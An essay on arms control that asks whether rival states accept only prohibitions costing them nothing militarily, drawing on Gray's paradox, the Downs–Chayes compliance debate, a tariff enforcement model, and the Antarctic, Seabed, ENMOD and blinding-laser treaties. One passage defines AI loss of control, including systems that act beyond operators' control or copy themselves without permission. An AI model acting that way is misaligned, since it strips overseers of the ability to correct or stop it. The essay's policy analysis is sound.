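# Prohibitions that cost rival states nothing militarily, from Cold War arms control to AI loss of control

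## What does it mean for a prohibition to cost a state nothing?

Arms control agreements between states limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons. Some forbid things that nobody was about to do. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, where neither planned to put any. A militarily costless prohibition like this one bans a weapon, capability or use that a state would have forgone anyway, so it takes away no military option the state wants.

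Sceptics of arms control think that agreements between rivals are generally like this one, and conclude that they only record restraint that states would have shown anyway. The claim comes in three strengths, which need different evidence. The absolute version holds that rivals accept only costless bans, and a single well-documented counterexample refutes it. The majority version holds that most of the bans rivals accept are costless, and testing it requires classifying the agreements. There are many of them. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States had joined since 1961. The selection version holds only that costless bans are overrepresented among existing agreements. This is a selection effect, which arises because existing agreements are the ones states chose to make, not a random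 sample of possible ones.

An invented example shows how these versions differ. Suppose diplomats from two rival states consider 100 possible bans, of which 20 would be costless and 80 would cost at least one of the states something. They agree on 16 of the costless bans and 24 of the costly ones. Costless bans then make up 40 per cent of the agreements but only 20 per cent of the candidates, so the selection version is true. The majority version is false, and the absolute version is even further from the truth. The selection version is the most plausible, and it can be true even if many agreements changed what states did. It is also hard to check, because governments leave few records of the bans they considered and dropped.

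### Cost compared with what?

A prohibition's cost to a state should be measured against what the state would have done if neither it nor its rival had been bound by an agreement. Measuring against an unlimited arms race makes almost any treaty look like a large sacrifice. The strategist Colin Gray warned against that comparison in *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989), a study for the US Naval War College. He expected tight budgets, and probably a fading sense of threat, to restrain the superpowers in the 1990s whether or not they signed anything. A treaty that only wrote those limits down would have cost neither side anything.

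The comparison includes the rival's freedom to build the weapon because states build some weapons only out of fear. Two states may each build a missile because each expects the other to. Both might welcome a ban, which would save them the expense, but they would have built the missile without it, so the ban is not costless in the sense used here.

Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a prohibition. Budgets, prototypes and internal planning papers are the best evidence, but even they can mislead, since a government with no plan for a weapon may still want to keep the option of building it. A ban that removes that option has a cost even if it ends no existing programme. In *Arms Control in the Emerging Deterrence Context*, Payne and Trachtenberg (2023) object to fixed limits on nuclear forces largely because limits that last for years take away flexibility a state may need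 when its circumstances change.

### Why a ban may be free

A ban on a weapon that is useless, or so inferior that no general staff wants it, will probably continue to cost a state nothing. A ban on a weapon that nobody can yet build also costs nothing at first, but it starts to cost states something once the technology exists.

A prohibition may also cost a state nothing because the state has already renounced what it bans, but this holds only while the state's policy stays the same. The United States stopped testing nuclear warheads in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty ever since, although the Senate rejected it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from the National Institute for Public Policy, counts this restraint as a heavy cost because, in her view, the country lost much of its skill in developing and producing warheads. If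 she is right, an American government might one day want to resume testing, and a binding ban would stand in its way.

A permitted weapon may also do the job of the forbidden one. An army that can cover a border with sensors and artillery gives up little by renouncing mines. The ban changes what the state buys, but the state can replace whatever it loses.

Accidental war is an odd case because no state wants it, yet the precautions against it can require military sacrifices. Arms Control Wonk's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (2018) lists the aims that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out in 1961 in one of the field's founding books, including avoiding a war that neither side wants. A government gives up nothing it values by promising not to start a nuclear war by mistake. But keeping that promise might mean taking missiles off high alert, and commanders can have good reasons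 to keep them on alert.

### Whose cost, and when

The same prohibition can cost one state nothing militarily and weaken another. The Ottawa Treaty, in force since 1999, bans antipersonnel land mines. The United States has not joined, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, its stated reason is that mines are integral to South Korea's defence against an invasion from the North. A country with no such border to defend can sign at no military cost. Gray illustrated the general point with fleets, arguing that a superior battle fleet serves an island power for defence but serves a continental power that already dominates on land for expansion. Equal cuts to both fleets would therefore leave the island power exposed, while only limiting the continental power's ability to expand.

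Sceptics often have this kind of lopsided bargain in mind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against missiles. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, reads it as a Soviet attempt to hold back American technology in a field where the Soviet Union lagged. On that reading, the United States gave up a good deal and the Soviet Union very little.

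Officials within a state also disagree about what it wants. Gray mentions reports, which he does not vouch for, that some of the first President Bush's most senior advisers urged him to offer far deeper troop cuts than the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought prudent. If so, the two groups judged the military cost of the same cuts differently. Anyone who says a ban costs "the United States" nothing is adopting one group's view, usually without saying so.

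A prohibition that costs a state nothing when it signs can become a burden later, so a claim that a ban is costless should specify when. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, did not bind China. Payne and Trachtenberg argue that Washington accepted the treaty's limits in a much more benign setting, and that by 2023, with China's arsenal growing, the same limits had become a burden. The United States left the ABM Treaty altogether. Payne recounts in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (2020) that it withdrew in 2002 to build defences against small attacks by what it called rogue states.

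### Costs that are not military

A state can have no use for a weapon and still dislike a ban on it, usually because of inspections. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes the technical problem as proving compliance to an adversary without becoming more vulnerable to its spies. A government that is willing to give up a weapon may still be unwilling to let foreign officers walk around the base where it would have kept it.

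Roberts also points out that agreements on chemical, biological and conventional arms increasingly reach into private business, because forbidden work could take place in a privately owned plant. But commerce can also give a state a reason to join an agreement, whatever it thinks of the weapon. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not sell certain industrially useful chemicals to states outside it.

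The effect on prestige is harder to assess. Trachtenberg contends that the leaders of Russia and China see the stability Washington wants to preserve as an order that makes them second-class powers. If so, they might resent even a ban that took no weapon from them. Refusing an agreement also does political harm, at least in a democracy. Gray thought a democracy could not "just say no" for long when the political climate favoured agreement.

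These costs can make a negotiation fail. But when a state rejects a ban because of inspectors, exporters or pride, or accepts one for the sake of trade or reputation, its decision does not show whether it wanted the weapon.

### Bans, ceilings and red lines

A prohibition rules something out altogether, while a numerical ceiling allows it up to a limit. New START, for example, permitted each side 1,550 deployed warheads until the treaty expired in February 2026 (RAND, *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe*, 2026). A ceiling can also cost a state nothing if negotiators set it at or above the number the state meant to deploy. The two differ in how they are verified, since one confirmed weapon proves a violation of a total ban, whereas checking a ceiling requires a count. Both also depend on penalties for violations. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961, in the article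 that Roberts revisits, that good inspectors will not deter a would-be cheat who expects to escape or absorb the penalty.

In debates about artificial intelligence, the corresponding term is "red line", meaning a categorical prohibition on certain uses of an AI system or certain behaviour by the system itself. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) covers both harmful uses by humans and harmful autonomous behaviour. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, presses governments to agree on such prohibitions. One danger its signatories cite is that people will find it increasingly hard to exert meaningful control over advanced systems.

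That last danger is called AI loss of control. It occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Definitions vary a good deal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report as describing it as at least one system operating beyond *anyone's* control. That is narrower, because it excludes a stolen system that the thieves control. A loss-of-control line is an agreed prohibition meant to prevent loss of control, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission.

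### Gray's paradox

Gray also made the best-known argument that arms control between enemies achieves little. *House of Cards* (1992) reviews the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks from 1969 onward, and draws from them what Gray called the arms control paradox. He argued that the more strongly states want to fight one another, the less interested they are in limits that matter. They can reach agreement where they need it least, so arms control is either impossible or unimportant.

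The argument is that states arm because of their political quarrels. They will not bargain away the arms that serve a quarrel while it lasts, and once it ends they have little reason left to bargain. Payne also quotes someone from the opposing side, Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, who later said that the political relationship had driven the success or failure of arms control "much more than the other way around". Brown's position gives the remark weight, though "much more" leaves room for arms control to have had some influence on the political relationship.

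Gray had been more guarded in the naval study, three years before the book. There he placed himself among those who found arms control "modestly unhelpful", but he conceded that this school and its "modestly useful" opposite both had trouble with evidence. He wrote that if treaties had made little visible difference, the cause might be the superpowers' ambitions and the size of their arsenals. A country with 12,000 or 13,000 strategic warheads can absorb many mistakes in its arms control policy.

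In 2023, Payne and Trachtenberg repeated Gray's claim that arms control works best when it is least needed. Trachtenberg built his 2025 article around it, noting that the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain or France. Dodge put the argument in its strongest form in August 2026, writing that hostile countries "will not consent to agreements that meaningfully limit their capabilities" where those capabilities serve their priority interests.

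These authors all wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, which Gray and Payne helped to found, and the institute is an advocate in this debate. Dodge concludes that the United States is probably safer without arms control treaties of the kind it has usually made. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, applauded President Trump for letting that treaty lapse. Payne wrote the foreword to Dodge's study, and Trachtenberg cites the paper he had written with Payne as the source for Gray's saying. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that readers should count it as one argument restated rather than as several independent findings.

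Gray's paradox differs slightly from the claim that rivals ban only what neither side wants, because it concerns hostility between states rather than the thing they ban. Bitter enemies can agree to renounce something neither has a use for, and Gray can call that agreement "unimportant". But he would be right only if an agreement that removes no wanted weapon can do no good. Schelling and Halperin's first aim suggests otherwise, since an agreement that averted an accidental war would matter a great deal.

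Gray's theory that agreement comes easiest to those who need it least also risks being circular. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia, have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals, which looks awkward for the theory. A defender of Gray can reply that the limits were trivial, or that they came when relations had already eased, and either reply may be correct. But supporting either one requires evidence from outside the treaty about what each side would have built without it. If signing a limit is taken as proof that the limit did not matter, no agreement could ever count against the theory.

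The institute's own complaints are also hard to reconcile with the idea that neither side gives anything up. It says that the ABM Treaty kept the United States from defending itself and that restraint on testing eroded American nuclear expertise. Dodge adds that Japan and Germany built well beyond the naval tonnage they had agreed to between the wars, and that Moscow broke agreements when it suited. A state that signs a limit and then cheats wanted what the limit forbade. These complaints describe a bargain in which the United States bears the whole loss and its rival gives up nothing, either because the ban doesn't cover what the rival wants or because the rival ignores it.

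## Why would rivals choose the prohibitions that cost them least?

Gray blamed hostility between states for the emptiness of arms control. Another explanation assumes only that governments choose which treaties to write, so it applies even to states that aren't hostile to each other. It came out of a 1990s dispute, mostly about trade and pollution, over why states keep their promises.

Both sides agreed that states usually do what their treaties require. One group, which its critics named the managerial school, took this as proof that treaties work without much punishment. Its best-known members, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued in *On compliance* (1993) that states are generally inclined to comply. Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every commitment, so a ministry normally follows the existing rule, and anyone inside it who proposes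 an open violation has a lot of persuading to do. When a state falls short, the school usually blames vague treaty language, a lack of money or administrative skill, or changed circumstances.

Other members doubted that punishment could work at all. Ronald Mitchell noted that a single breach may not be worth a response, and that retaliation can hurt states that kept the rules. Oran Young wrote that arrangements built on enforcement are "not of much use in international society". The school preferred better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help for states that struggle, and more openness about what each state is doing.

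### The school orchestra

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the record of compliance but rejected the lesson drawn from it. They described a school board member who has supported cuts to the music budget and wants to know whether the cuts did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding, counting the mistakes. Both sets of orchestras make few, although hers rehearse 75 per cent less than before, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, which a count of mistakes would not reveal.

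Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep. A high compliance rate could therefore mean either that states keep whatever promises they make or that they promise only what needs little enforcement, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Chayes and Chayes knew that states can comply with a treaty that fails to achieve its purpose. They mention that members of the international whaling convention complied fully with their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. They also thought that nobody could measure the general level of compliance, and asked how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They offered the idea that states tend to comply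 as a useful working assumption. Downs and colleagues objected mainly to the policy advice that the school based on this assumption.

### Depth of cooperation

To compare how demanding treaties are, Downs and colleagues proposed measuring the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Ideally they would have measured how much of the possible joint benefit a treaty captures, but nobody knows what the perfect treaty in a given field would achieve. On their practical definition, a militarily costless prohibition has roughly zero depth in military terms. The match is not exact because depth concerns behaviour, so it misses the value of an option that a state wants to keep but has no plan to use.

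A treaty's depth depends on what the state would have done without it. The article suggests estimating this from the state's behaviour at the time of signing or from the trend in the preceding years, which can give very different answers. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, adds 10 a year, and signs a five-year treaty capping it at 120. The treaty requires no cut to the arsenal the state had at signing and even allows growth, but it prevents 30 of the 150 missiles the state would have had if the trend continued. If the finance ministry was about to stop the programme at 115 anyway, the treaty prevents none.

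### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

Downs and colleagues then used a model of a trade treaty to show why states might avoid depth even when they would gain from it. In the model, two states repeatedly set tariffs on each other's goods. Each does better in any one period by keeping its own tariff high, whatever the other does, yet both would rather have two low tariffs than two high ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a treaty, each tariff is 100 per cent. A treaty would cut both by the same amount, *x* percentage points.

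The article's appendix gives each state a quadratic utility function. For equal cuts it reduces to two short expressions. The benefit to a state in each period when both keep the treaty is

B(x) = αx + βx²

and the extra amount a state could gain in one period by cheating while the other complies is

T(x) = τx²

Here α and τ are positive constants, and β can have either sign.

The difference between the two expressions explains the result. Without a treaty, each state has already chosen the tariff that suits it best, so lowering it slightly does the state almost no harm, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height. But each state gains from the other's cut from the first percentage point, so a small mutual cut is nearly all benefit. As the cut grows, each state has more to gain by returning to its preferred tariff. Doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating,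 while the benefit of the mutual cut always grows less than fourfold.

The threat of punishment can hold the treaty together. If one state cheats, both return to 100 per cent tariffs for a number of periods, and the cheat loses the treaty's benefit in each of them. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a gain in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same gain now. A punishment of *n* periods deters cheating if

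T(x) ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) × B(x)

The sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, about 1.85 for two, and 19 for a punishment that never ends. In the model, deterring cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut takes two periods of punishment, so the gain from cheating must be more than 0.95 times the treaty's benefit per period but no more than about 1.85 times. Even endless punishment cannot deter cheating on cuts deeper than 37.19 per cent, the depth at which the gain from cheating reaches 19 times the benefit.

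The 37.19 per cent figure depends on the constants and the discount factor, so it is not an estimate of anything in the world. States that cared more about the future could sustain deeper cuts. The general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, so states unable or unwilling to threaten much will settle for shallow ones.

For weapons, this means a state can rely on a deep ban only if its rival would gain less by cheating than it would lose from the response. The treaty need not specify the response, since a state can threaten to build the same weapon. In the model, each state can also see the other's tariff, but weapons are easier to hide, and inspections thorough enough to find them may give away military secrets.

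### What the treaties show

The best-known statistic in this debate comes from a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998), which reported work by Downs and two colleagues on fifty multilateral environmental agreements. All fifty were in force, signed by the United States and listed in a United Nations register. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify with confidence, for example because they mentioned only "appropriate action". Ten specified sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines, or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.74.

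The correlation is strong, but the scoring limits what it can prove. The researchers measured depth as the change in behaviour between the signing of an agreement and recent published accounts of its effects. This credits the treaty with every later change, including those that new technology would have brought anyway. It also measures what a treaty achieved, which may differ from what it required. The correlation could arise because states attach penalties to treaties that require more, or because penalties make states do more. Either would show that enforcement matters, but only the first would show that states choose shallow treaties when they cannot enforce deep ones. Downs called the measure crude and recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism". The fifty treaties also came from a register of environmental agreements, so the pattern may not hold for arms control.

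The history of trade rules is more direct evidence of what states demand before they accept deeper commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings take effect unless every member objects. Downs argues from the negotiating record that governments would not have reached an agreement without the stronger enforcement.

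Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945. Some, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow, do not limit weapons at all. The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed do, but they conclude that these treaties kept both superpowers on the course they were already following, since neither had a cost-effective plan for major weapons in those places or a mission that required them. By October 1963, more than three years before the outer space treaty, the American ambassador to the United Nations had publicly disclaimed any intention of putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

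The nuclear ceilings of the 1970s look shallow too. A 1972 interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Later treaties went much further. The 1991 START treaty cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues admitted that they had "no easy answer" to such cases, which looked deep and carried little formal enforcement. But they doubted that the cuts could be judged against earlier Soviet weapons programmes, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and those programmes were a poor guide to what Russia would have done without a treaty. Nobody, they wrote, would measure the depth of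 NATO by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards. This doubt is reasonable for START but less persuasive for the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers signed when few people expected the Soviet state to disappear.

Violations offer another check, because they should come disproportionately from the treaties that require states to give up the most. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Ambiguous clauses or a shortage of administrators do not explain thousands of extra tons.

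### The managerial reply

A managerialist can concede that states choose treaties that demand little of them, yet still deny that what they would have done without a treaty is fixed. Chayes and Chayes described treaty-making as a learning process in which governments discover and revise their interests. Before American negotiators can take a position on arms, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and others must debate it, and the debate may change what the government wants. If so, a treaty can seem to require little change when it is signed because the negotiations have already moved both sides towards its terms.

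It is hard to tell how much the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, changed what polluters did. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that it codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. A managerialist could answer that companies acted early partly because they saw the treaty coming. Downs's later article favours a commercial explanation, in which the big American producers had developed substitutes and so had a reason to lobby for the ban. Both anticipation of the treaty and commercial interest may have contributed.

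The two schools also explain the same success differently. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could easily check, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists credit the clearer and more visible rule. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both, because ports could punish only the violations they could detect, and tanker owners had little reason to fear inspectors who could not detain their ships.

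The more important reply is that a shallow agreement might, over time, draw states into regular contact, teach them about a shared problem and make them willing to accept more. Downs called those who rely on this process transformationalists. They want treaties to start with nearly universal membership, soft obligations, near-unanimous decisions and no coercion. Among the fifty environmental agreements, the researchers found fourteen that had begun this way and seven that had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement among the seven was 53 per cent deeper, and their membership had grown by an average of 308 per cent. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing.

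Twenty-one agreements are too few to settle the matter, and the same result means that more than two-thirds of the soft agreements achieved something. The recommended alternative also works poorly for rivals. A group of willing states can agree on strict pollution rules and admit reluctant ones later, but two rivals cannot begin by leaving one of them out, so their choice may be between a shallow agreement and none. Downs conceded that starting with willing states may accomplish almost nothing in security when it excludes the states that matter.

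### Who gains more?

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Realists, who think that states must look to their own survival because no higher authority will protect them, argue that rivals also care about relative gains, meaning who gains more. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote a state's view of a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco expected k to be larger towards a long-standing enemy than towards an ally.

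Suppose a missile ban is worth 4 units to one state and 6 to its rival, and k is the weight the first state gives to that 2-unit gap. If k is 1, the first state values the deal at 4 − 2 = 2 and signs. If k is 3, it values the deal at 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses, even though the ban would leave it better off and nobody would cheat. John Mearsheimer took up the argument in the mid-1990s when he attacked the idea that international institutions keep the peace. He thought that fear of cheating and concern about relative gains both limit cooperation, most of all in military affairs, where a rival can use an advantage to attack.

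The end of the Cold War fits this reasoning. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from a Washington defence think tank, describes each superpower as constantly afraid that the other was seeking unilateral advantage, and argues that limits and reductions became relatively easy to negotiate once the Soviet collapse removed that fear. In Grieco's terms, k had fallen. But the collapse also removed much of the funding and purpose for the weapons, so one cannot tell from the history which change mattered more.

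The relative-gains and enforcement arguments lead to different predictions about two rivals who can see all of each other's weapons and rebuild quickly if the other cheats. The enforcement argument implies that they should be able to agree on deep cuts. Realists, who emphasize relative gains, would still expect a lopsided deal to fail. Managerialists would expect the ability to punish cheating to make little difference.

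### From shallow to costless

None of these arguments implies that rivals accept only bans that require no sacrifice. States concerned about relative gains, for example, need those gains to be balanced. If the missile ban in the example were worth 5 units to each side, both would sign however large k was, even if each had to scrap a weapon it valued. If one side would gain more, negotiators can try to balance the deal by having it give up something else. They may struggle to show that two different sacrifices are equal, but a ban on something neither side wants avoids that problem. That makes such bans easier to agree on, which supports the selection version of the sceptics' claim but not the absolute one.

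The tariff model is even clearer evidence against the absolute version of the claim. The first few percentage points of a tariff cut are the easiest to enforce, because the temptation to cheat starts out much smaller than the benefit of cooperating. Even a single period of punishment can sustain some cut. The model therefore predicts that states unable to enforce deep treaties will agree on modest ones that change their behaviour a little. Downs and colleagues also use the word "modest" to describe how far most treaties require states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

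A sceptic could reasonably reply that tariffs can be changed one point at a time, while weapons bans often can't be adjusted so gradually. A ban on a whole class of weapon may require a larger sacrifice than either side can enforce. The rivals might then set a loose ceiling on a weapon they want and ban outright only one they don't. If that is right, agreements that require no military sacrifice should be more common among bans than among ceilings. Negotiators can reduce the difficulty by banning a weapon only above a certain range or in certain places, but they can't always find a useful dividing line.

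Bans that require no military sacrifice are also hard for the theory to explain. In the tariff model, a cut of zero tempts nobody to cheat but also benefits nobody. Under Grieco's formula, both sides are indifferent to a deal that is worth nothing to either. Yet governments have spent years negotiating such bans, so they must have expected benefits that neither calculation includes, such as reassurance about a rival's plans or credit with voters at home.

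## Which bans prohibited what neither side wanted?

Four agreements are most often cited as bans that took nothing of military value from their signatories. They cover Antarctica (1959), nuclear weapons on the ocean floor (1971), hostile changes to the environment (1977) and lasers built to blind people (1995). The evidence about what each side had planned or tested is uneven, but it suggests that the military loss ranged from almost none to small but real.

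### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there, though governments may use soldiers and military aircraft to support scientific work. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other states signed it in December 1959.

Armed forces had operated in Antarctica before the treaty. In the southern summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men there, partly to practise operating in polar cold, but the expedition was useful mainly as practice for the Arctic, where American and Soviet forces might have fought. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, in a dispute over a peninsula that Argentina, Britain and Chile all claimed. The treaty dealt with such disputes by freezing every claim, which was probably worth more to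 most members than the military clauses.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare attempts to restrain weapons since antiquity. They attribute the success of the bans in Antarctica and on the Moon to a clear dividing line and to the low military value of putting weapons in either place. The Antarctic Treaty did rule out a possible nuclear test site, but both superpowers already had test sites and neither was testing when it was signed in late 1959. The treaty also lets observers from the main parties visit any station at any time, a right the Soviet Union refused to grant on its own territory. Granting it in Antarctica posed little risk to the Soviet Union because there were no military secrets there.

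### The seabed

The Seabed Treaty bars its members from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor, according to the text reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* explains that the ban starts 12 miles from the coast, and members may observe one another's activities beyond that line. The treaty does not restrict the submarines that both sides were arming with nuclear missiles.

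In May 1968 the heads of the main American foreign policy and defence agencies met to discuss a draft of this treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's declassified *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was asked what the Pentagon had in mind for the seabed. He listed four ideas: a submarine carrying intercontinental missiles, a vehicle called Turtle that would crawl or sit on the bottom, a three-part submersible called Sinbad, and Rocksite, a scheme for putting missiles in tunnels. None was in the Pentagon's five-year programme. Another official said that one small research submarine that could reach 4,000 feet had cost $60 million, and that a working weapons system would cost enormously more.

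A Pentagon memorandum from the following month, which accompanies the *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)* (1968), records the agencies' agreement that the proposed ban would prohibit "no weapon systems in current or projected DOD plans". The agencies also agreed that most fixed seabed systems would cost more than either submarines or land-based missiles.

The Joint Chiefs opposed the seabed ban anyway, seeing in it "a potential for grave harm". They repeated the phrase in April 1969, in a paper attached to Ware (1969), *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, and explained that they were worried about future programmes, not current ones. The Soviet Union had far more land to spread its missiles across and poorer access to deep water, so the Chiefs thought closing the seabed would favour Moscow. They had no plan to use the seabed themselves,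 but Wheeler had asked his colleagues to think 20 years ahead, and they wanted to keep the option.

Their advice did shape the bargaining over what to leave out. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to demilitarise the seabed completely and open every installation to inspection. That would have cost the United States something at once, because the navy relied on listening devices on the ocean floor to track submarines. The Chiefs wanted any ban to cover only fixed weapons of mass destruction, with no article on inspection. By their account the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviet Union had "little or nothing" there to inspect. Keeny and Halperin, in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written for the White House that April, called the Soviet draft unacceptable. (This is the Halperin who had written with Schelling.)

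The final treaty did not ban the listening devices, and it relied on members' own observation to check compliance. It did not ban mobile systems either, and of Wheeler's four ideas, the United States went on to develop only the missile submarine, as Trident. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had similarly allowed an activity the parties wanted to continue, underground nuclear testing.

The Federation of American Scientists quotes President Nixon as hoping to "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1968, also had a tactical reason for negotiating the ban. Other countries were already calling for complete demilitarisation, and he thought a good American proposal was the best defence. On this view, a ban that gave up nothing of military value could head off a much more restrictive one. Secretary of State Dean Rusk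 also hoped to save money. The Pentagon disputed that anyone could identify the savings, and it had a point, since cancelling a weapon that nobody had planned to buy saves little.

The Geneva disarmament conference's agenda gave priority to a ban on all nuclear tests and a halt to producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*. It listed the seabed under "Other Collateral Measures". Smith (1969), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, asked the White House for permission to propose a seabed treaty because it was the only item on the conference's list "that appears to be negotiable". Selection effects usually have to be inferred from a finished set of treaties, but here the memorandum shows that the director chose the seabed because it looked easiest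 to negotiate.

American papers are poor evidence of what Soviet planners wanted. If the Chiefs were right about geography, the Soviet Union gave up even less than the United States.

### Weather over Laos

The Environmental Modification Convention deals with deliberately changing natural processes, such as storms or ocean currents, to harm another member. Scharre and Lamberth trace it to American concern in the early 1970s about what *future* technology might allow. But by then the United States had already spent several years trying to change the weather in a war.

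From March 1967 to July 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over parts of Indochina, mainly Laos, to lengthen the rainy season and turn the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, into mud. Pentagon officials told a Senate subcommittee at a closed hearing in March 1974 that crews had flown about 2,600 sorties, at a cost of roughly $3.6 million a year. Defence intelligence analysts estimated that rainfall had risen by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but the officials conceded that nobody could verify the results.

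The United States had wanted this weapon enough to use it for five years. Whether the convention took anything away from it depends on the starting date. The flights stopped almost five years before governments signed the convention in May 1977, and in the meantime the United States had renounced hostile use of the environment on its own. When it was signed, the convention prohibited nothing the Pentagon was doing or is known to have been planning.

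The last flight came two days after the *New York Times* exposed the programme, which suggests that embarrassment ended the flights at least as much as disappointing results did. If so, before any treaty existed, the press and Congress may have taken away an option that part of the military would rather have kept. The convention then made that option harder to restore. A sceptic can fairly say that the convention recorded restraint already under way, but not that neither side had ever wanted the weapon.

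States give up even less because the convention applies only to techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. Meeting one of the three conditions is enough, so a repeat of the Laos campaign, which covered a large area over several monsoons, could well break the rule, but clearing fog from an airfield for a morning would not. The convention also does not forbid research, or the development of techniques that a state says are for peaceful use.

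Scharre and Lamberth count environmental weapons among those that would "undoubtedly have military value". The one wartime trial on record does not support that much certainty. The programme was so cheap that it was worth flying even if it achieved little, and its managers could not show how much it had achieved.

### Lasers that blind

The blinding-laser protocol is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty about arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the unaided eye. Armies may still use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, and lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or attack optical equipment. They do not break the protocol if these lasers incidentally blind someone.

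States would not have agreed to the ban without these exceptions. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, recounts that Sweden proposed a ban without success during the original negotiations. Some governments doubted that blinding a soldier inflicted unnecessary suffering, and some feared that a ban would also cover other lasers their armies depended on. The United States resisted a ban until 1995.

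Watts cites reports that by then the US Army alone had at least ten laser systems in development and that most major military powers had their own programmes, although these seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical devices. Soldiers could mount one of the American systems, the Laser Countermeasure System, on a rifle. In September 1995 the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind permanently. In October the negotiators in Vienna adopted the protocol, and that autumn the army cancelled the rifle-mounted system.

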